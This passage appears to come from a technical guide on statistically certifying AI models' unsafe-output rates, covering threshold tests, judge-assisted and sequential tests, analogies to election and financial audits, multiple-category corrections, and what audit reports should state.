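To decide whether a claim stands, someone has to choose a threshold, a failure rate that would be unacceptable. The auditor then assumes that the model's true failure rate is at or above the threshold (the null hypothesis). The auditor rejects this assumption and certifies the model only if a model at the threshold would produce as few unsafe outputs as the audit found, or fewer, less than 5% of the time. This is the same as requiring the one-sided 95% upper limit on the failure rate to be below the threshold. If the sample is too small, the upper limit will be above the threshold and the auditor can't certify the model.

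Developers may prefer to ask whether the audit's result differs significantly from their own figure, but that test is easier to pass when the auditor re-grades fewer outputs. Suppose a developer reports that 2% of outputs are unsafe and the true rate is 4%. If an auditor re-grades 100 random outputs, there is a 79% chance that the result will not differ significantly from 2%. A certification test with a 3% threshold would require all 100 outputs to be safe, and this model would pass only 1.7% of the time.

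The auditor can wrongly certify a model that fails too often, which harms the people who use it or are exposed to it, or wrongly refuse to certify an acceptable model, which wastes the developer's time and money. Under PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on sampling in financial audits, wrongly accepting misstated accounts makes an audit ineffective, while wrongly rejecting sound ones makes it less efficient, because further work would ordinarily correct the mistake. The certification test also treats the two errors differently. It caps the chance of wrongly certifying at 5%, but the chance of wrongly refusing depends on the sample size and on how far the model's true failure rate is below the threshold.

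| Threshold | Most unsafe outputs allowed in 500 | Chance that the model in the running case passes |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 | Under 1% |
| 3% | 8 | 15% |
| 4% | 12 | 59% |
| 5% | 16 | 91% |

The model's true rate is 2.38%, so it should fail at the 2% threshold and pass at the other three. At the 3% threshold, it would wrongly fail 85% of the time.

The threshold has to be higher than the reported rate. If the true rate were exactly the reported 2.0%, the model would pass a test with a 2.0% threshold at most 5% of the time, no matter how many outputs the auditor graded. The two sides should agree on the threshold before anyone sees any labels.

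An auditor who can't certify a model hasn't shown that its failure rate is too high. To show that the rate is above 2%, the auditor would need to find at least 16 unsafe outputs in 500. Any count from 5 to 15 is inconclusive, and a typical sample from the running case contains 12.

### A test that uses the judge's verdicts

*Noisy but Valid* describes a certification test that combines a small set of human labels with a judge's verdicts on a much larger set of outputs. With t as the threshold, it works like this:

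1. People label a random sample, and the auditor calculates the judge's sensitivity and specificity on it.
2. The auditor works out what share of outputs the judge would flag if the true failure rate were exactly t. This is the adjusted threshold, a = sensitivity × t + (1 − specificity) × (1 − t).
3. The auditor subtracts a safety margin from a, to allow for chance and for errors in the two estimated rates. The margin is 1.645 × √[a(1 − a)/N + t² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁ + (1 − t)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀].
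4. The auditor certifies the model if the judge's flagged share is below the result.

N is the number of outputs the judge graded, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of unsafe and safe outputs in the human-graded sample. The value 1.645 sets the risk of wrongly certifying the claim at 5%.

In a typical sample from the running case, the judge flags seven of 12 unsafe outputs and three of 488 safe ones. A threshold of 5% then becomes an adjusted threshold of 0.583 × 5% + 0.0061 × 95% = 3.5%. Subtracting the margin of 1.3 points gives a limit of 2.2%, and the judge flagged 2.0% of the full list, just below that limit. The table compares this test with a direct test that uses only the 500 human labels.

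| Threshold | Flagged share must be below | Test using the judge (2.0% flagged) | Direct test (12 unsafe in 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.4% | Not certified | Not certified |
| 4% | 1.8% | Not certified | Certified |
| 5% | 2.2% | Certified | Certified |

The lowest threshold the auditor could certify is just over 4.5% with the judge and about 3.9% without it. The judge adds no power here because the test, like the Rogan-Gladen correction, uses the human labels only to measure the judge's errors. Nearly all of the margin comes from the small sample of human labels, so having the judge grade more outputs would barely help.

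*Noisy but Valid* derives when the judge does help in large samples. With p as the true failure rate and J as Youden's J, the condition is:

J² × p(1 − p) > t² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/p + (1 − t)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/(1 − p)

For the judge in the running case, the right-hand side is about four times the left at a threshold of 5%. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 99.8% specificity would meet the condition.

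The experiments used toxic comments, hate speech and responses from Alpaca-7B. All the methods kept wrongful certifications to about 5%. The test beat direct testing when the judge was good, but tests based on PPI usually beat the test, especially when the judge was poor. In the running case, PPI++ on the log-odds scale would give an upper limit of about 3.4%, so using the judge this way can add some power.

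The paper says its error control holds in finite samples, but its theorem allows the risk to exceed 5% by an amount that shrinks with the square root of the sample sizes, including the number of unsafe outputs. With 12 unsafe outputs, 1/√12 is about 0.29, so the theorem offers little assurance. The paper acknowledges that its approximations may be imprecise when failures are rare. It also warns against choosing a judge using the same labels that later measure the judge's errors.

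Constrained maximum likelihood, the compromise method from Shen and colleagues, also combines the two sources. It keeps the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate within 75% intervals calculated from the human labels. For the typical sample, these are roughly 42% to 72% for sensitivity and 0.4% to 1.3% for false alarms. The best fit is a failure rate of 2.4%, with both of the judge's rates well inside their intervals, so the constraints do not change the estimate. They matter more when the human sample and the full list imply different failure rates. The method does not limit the risk of wrongly certifying, so an auditor could report its estimate but should not base a pass on it.

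### Stopping early or enlarging the sample

An ordinary 95% limit is valid only for a sample size that doesn't depend on the results. An auditor may reasonably want to stop after finding no unsafe outputs in 200 labels, or to grade another 500 after narrowly failing to certify a model, but either decision makes the sample size depend on the results. Each extra look at the data is another chance to get a pass by luck. According to *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, testing at the 5% level gives a false positive 8% of the time with two looks, 14% with five and 19% with ten. With unlimited looks, a false positive is certain. *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N* notes that researchers often regard adding participants and testing again as a legitimate way to increase power.

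The simplest remedy is to plan the looks in advance and divide the 5% risk between them. An auditor who wants the option of a second batch of 500 can allow a 2.5% risk at each look. With 12 unsafe outputs in the first 500, the upper limit is then 4.2% instead of 3.9%. If the second batch brings the total to 24 in 1,000, the limit falls to about 3.55%, compared with 3.4% if the auditor had planned a single look at 1,000.

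Sequential tests allow a look after every output. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains them as bets against the null hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. A bettor who becomes rich has therefore produced evidence against it. To test a 5% threshold in the running case, the auditor could bet that the true rate is the developer's 2%:

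- The running total starts at 1.
- Each safe output multiplies it by 0.98 / 0.95 = 1.03.
- Each unsafe output multiplies it by 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.4.
- The auditor certifies the model if the total reaches 20, which is 1 / 0.05.

If outputs are drawn independently and the true rate is 5% or more, the total has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however long the auditor continues. Certification takes 97 outputs if all are safe, and each unsafe output adds about 30 to that number. The model in the running case would need about 350 outputs on average. A bad bet would increase the number of labels needed, but not the risk of wrongly certifying the model.

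The interval version is a confidence sequence, which gives a new range after every output. *RiLACS* (Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas, 2021) defines a 95% confidence sequence as one with at least a 95% chance that every range contains the true value. The auditor can therefore stop at any point or continue past the planned sample, but the ranges are wider. For 12 unsafe outputs in 500, applying the same bet to every possible threshold gives an upper limit of about 4.5%, compared with 3.9% for a fixed sample. *CELEUS* (2026) applies the idea to language models, using easily computed scores prepared in advance to help narrow the interval, and stops when the interval reaches a target width.

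Some stopping rules don't limit the risk of a wrong decision. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops running a test once a Bayesian interval is narrow enough or has almost stopped shrinking. In nine trials of about 2,000 planned runs each, it cut 57% to 97% of the runs and changed the scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the measured rate is below 1%, the tool treats the interval as five times wider than it is, so that it doesn't stop before a rare event appears. None of the nine trials had a rate that low, though a separate analysis covers this safeguard. The tool saves computing when precision is the aim, but a narrow interval doesn't guarantee that the risk of wrongful certification is at most 5%.

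### How election audits handle the same problem

Election officials have used sequential tests to check vote counts. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) describes audits that continue until there is strong evidence for the reported winner or until people have counted every ballot by hand. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will stop short of a full count when the reported outcome is wrong.

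In the simplest version of these audits, the auditor draws ballots at random and keeps a running total like the one above. Suppose the reported winner received 60% of the valid votes. After allowing one percentage point for error, each ballot for the winner multiplies the total by 2 × 0.59 = 1.18, and each valid ballot for anyone else multiplies it by 2 × 0.41 = 0.82. If the total rises above 9.9, the audit confirms the result at a 10% risk limit. If it falls below 0.011, the audit moves to a full count. Fourteen straight ballots for the winner would be enough to confirm the result. On average, the audit needs 120 ballots if the winner's true share is 60%, 480 if it is 55% and 3,860 if it is 52%.

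A comparison audit needs fewer ballots because it checks the machine's reading of each ballot sampled. How many it needs depends on the margin of victory, as a share of all ballots cast, and on the errors found. With a 5% margin and a 10% risk limit, 96 ballots are enough if the machine misread none of them. One ballot misread in a way that added a single vote to the margin raises the number to 124. If the misreading instead gave a loser's vote to the winner, the number rises to 236, because a working system should almost never make that mistake. In Merced County, California, auditors confirmed two contests in 2011 by drawing 198 of 7,120 ballots and finding that all 198 matched the earlier reading.

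Several features of this method suit a safety audit. It confirms the reported result only when the evidence is strong enough, and weak evidence leads to more grading instead of a pass. The amount of grading also depends more on the margin than on the length of the list. In the running case, certifying a rate below 3% with a sequential test of independent draws would take about 4,200 outputs on average, even with the best possible bet, because 2.38% is so close to 3%. Lindeman and Stark also warn that an audit may be "mere theater" without convincing evidence that nobody has altered, added or lost ballots. The equivalent in a safety audit is a complete record of every attempt.

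The full count is harder to transfer to safety audits. A risk-limiting audit assumes that each ballot has a correct interpretation under rules fixed in advance, so a careful hand count settles the outcome. Safety raters can disagree and make mistakes even when they grade every output. With the rater error rates assumed earlier (90% sensitivity and 1% false alarms), a full count with one rater per output would give a failure rate of 3.1% instead of the true 2.38%, and the developer would fail at a 3% threshold because of rating errors. A full count therefore needs second reviews and a fallback for outputs that the definition doesn't settle.

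Judges also disagree with people more often than vote-counting systems should. A sample of 198 outputs from the running case would contain about three disagreements, compared with none in Merced. An election's threshold is already set because the candidate with the most votes wins, but someone has to choose the acceptable failure rate for a safety evaluation.

*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) adapts the approach to company accounts, where an AI system predicts how badly each transaction is misstated. The auditor samples transactions until a confidence sequence for the misstated share of the money is narrow enough. Good predictions reduce the number of transactions that people must check, and the method learns to ignore useless predictions. The guarantee holds whatever the quality of the predictions. A safety auditor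 could use a judge's scores in place of these predictions, and could weight by severity instead of money if both sides agreed on the weights.

### Tolerable and expected rates in financial audits

Financial auditors often test whether staff followed a control, such as approving each payment. Under the PCAOB standard, the sample size depends on the tolerable rate of deviations, the likely rate and the acceptable risk of relying on a control that doesn't work. For the tolerable rate, which corresponds to the threshold, the standard suggests 5% or less when the auditor relies heavily on the sample, and 10% or more when there is other evidence.

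As with unsafe outputs, an auditor who expects even a few deviations needs a larger sample. In the standard's example, with a tolerable rate of 5%, finding no deviations in 60 items can support reliance on the control, while finding two or more may not. The standard leaves the case of one deviation to the auditor's judgement. The exact upper limit on the deviation rate in that case is 7.7%, so a safety auditor applying a strict 5% threshold would refuse to certify.

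Under the standard, auditors ordinarily count a selected item they cannot examine as a deviation. In the running case, if raters found 12 unsafe outputs and could not grade another five of the 500, the total would be 17, one too many to certify a rate below 5%. Under the standard, the auditor also considers the cause of each deviation, because deliberate wrongdoing has wider implications than a mistake. A safety auditor who found that someone had edited an output should likewise treat this as more serious than an ordinary failure.

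### Testing many categories

When a safety evaluation covers 10 or 20 types of harm, the developer's claim determines whether the auditor needs a stricter test for each. If the claim is that every category is below its threshold, the auditor can test each one at the 5% level without correction. The claim passes only if every category passes its test, so if any category is above its threshold, the chance of wrongly passing the claim is at most the 5% chance of wrongly passing that category. Waudby-Smith and colleagues explain this reasoning for elections with several winners.

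It is difficult for every category to pass. If ten acceptable categories each had an independent 90% chance of passing, all ten would pass only 35% of the time. If the auditor divided 500 labels equally between ten categories, a category with 50 clean outputs would still have an upper limit of 5.8%, so no category could be certified below 5%.

A correction for testing multiple categories is necessary if the developer can advertise whichever ones pass. If 20 independent categories are all exactly at the threshold, and each has a 5% risk of being wrongly certified, the chance of certifying at least one by luck is up to 64%. Dividing the 5% risk by 20 for each category keeps that overall chance to at most 5%, but roughly doubles the number of clean outputs needed to certify a rate below 1%, from 299 to 597 per category.

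Auditors may also search for weak categories by choosing each case in light of earlier results. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that cases chosen this way can't be used to estimate average performance, because the auditor seeks out difficult ones, but can still show that a weak category exists. In one experiment, a system that extracted information from clinical notes agreed with people 88% of the time overall but only 58% in its worst category. A search that learned from each label concentrated on the weak categories.

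When a system passes such a search, the result shows only that this auditor's search found no large category below the standard. It would show that no such category exists only if the search were certain to find one eventually. In another experiment by Zhou and colleagues, audits that used less effective search strategies often passed systems with a planted weakness.

### How many changed verdicts would reverse the decision

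A pass can depend on a single disputed label. With 12 unsafe outputs in 500, the auditor can certify a rate below 4%, but one more unsafe verdict would prevent this. The auditor could still certify a rate below 5% with four more unsafe verdicts, but not with five. If the raters had initially disagreed on eight outputs and the adjudicator had called all of them safe, either certification could depend on the adjudicator's verdicts.

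An audit should state how many changed verdicts would reverse its decision and how many of the sampled outputs were disputed. In a stratified sample, the effect of a changed verdict depends on which group the output belongs to. With 100 flagged and 400 unflagged outputs in the sample, changing one verdict moves the estimated failure rate by 0.02 percentage points in the flagged group and by about 0.25 in the unflagged group.

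### Comparisons without reference labels

Sometimes nobody has reference labels, for example when a public agency wants to compare models in a language that has no safety benchmark. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, present SimpleAudit, a tool in which one model probes the model under test and a judge grades the conversation. Higher scores mean safer behaviour. They propose three checks before anyone relies on the scores, and report the results for eight Norwegian scenarios:

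- The scores should separate a normal model from a version with its refusals removed. With the larger probing models and judges, a random run of the normal model scored higher at least 89% of the time.
- The model under test should affect the scores more than the tool does. Its measured effect was 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for the probing model and 0.25 for the judge.
- The scores should be stable. For normal models, the average distance from the ten-run score fell from 8.3 points out of 100 with one run to 0.9 with nine.

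Passing these checks supports a claim that one model scored as safer than another with the same scenarios, instructions, probing model and judge. It is not enough to justify quoting a failure rate, issuing a certificate or making a claim about safety in general. The first check is fairly easy to pass, because removing a model's refusals makes a much larger difference than a buyer would usually see between two commercial models.

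Gautam and colleagues argue that a judge's general strictness should largely cancel out when the same judge grades two models. That is true only if the judge treats both models' outputs alike, and Fiedler's experiment showed that it may not. Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much of the judges' disagreement would cancel. They also compared the judges with a GPT-5 judge rather than with people. Of the cases that GPT-5 rated severe, the smallest judge rated 44% as minor or acceptable, while two larger judges did so for about 10%.

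In a comparison of two models for Norwegian public services, Borealis and Gemma 3, which model was safer depended on the type of scenario and the measure of risk. The paper therefore recommends publishing the scores, the differences between models, the rates of critical failures, the uncertainty, and the names of the judge and probing model together, instead of a ranking.

### What an audit report must state

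*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting medical trials, says that researchers should set their methods for interim looks in advance. A safety audit needs the same discipline. Its report should give:

- the exact claim, the definition of "unsafe", the threshold, the accepted risk of wrongly certifying, and the date on which both sides fixed them;
- the numbers of outputs listed, missing, sampled, impossible to grade and found unsafe, with each group's chance of selection;
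- how many raters graded each output, what they could see, how often they disagreed and who settled the disagreements;
- the estimator, the test and the stopping rule, with the result of every look, including any that did not lead to a decision;
- the estimated failure rate and its upper limit, with the figures from human labels alone beside any that use the judge;
- the judge's sensitivity and specificity on this model's outputs, with intervals;
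- every category tested, including those that failed, and any correction for testing several;
- the decision, worded as "certified below the threshold", "shown to be above it" or "neither", and the number of changed verdicts that would reverse it.
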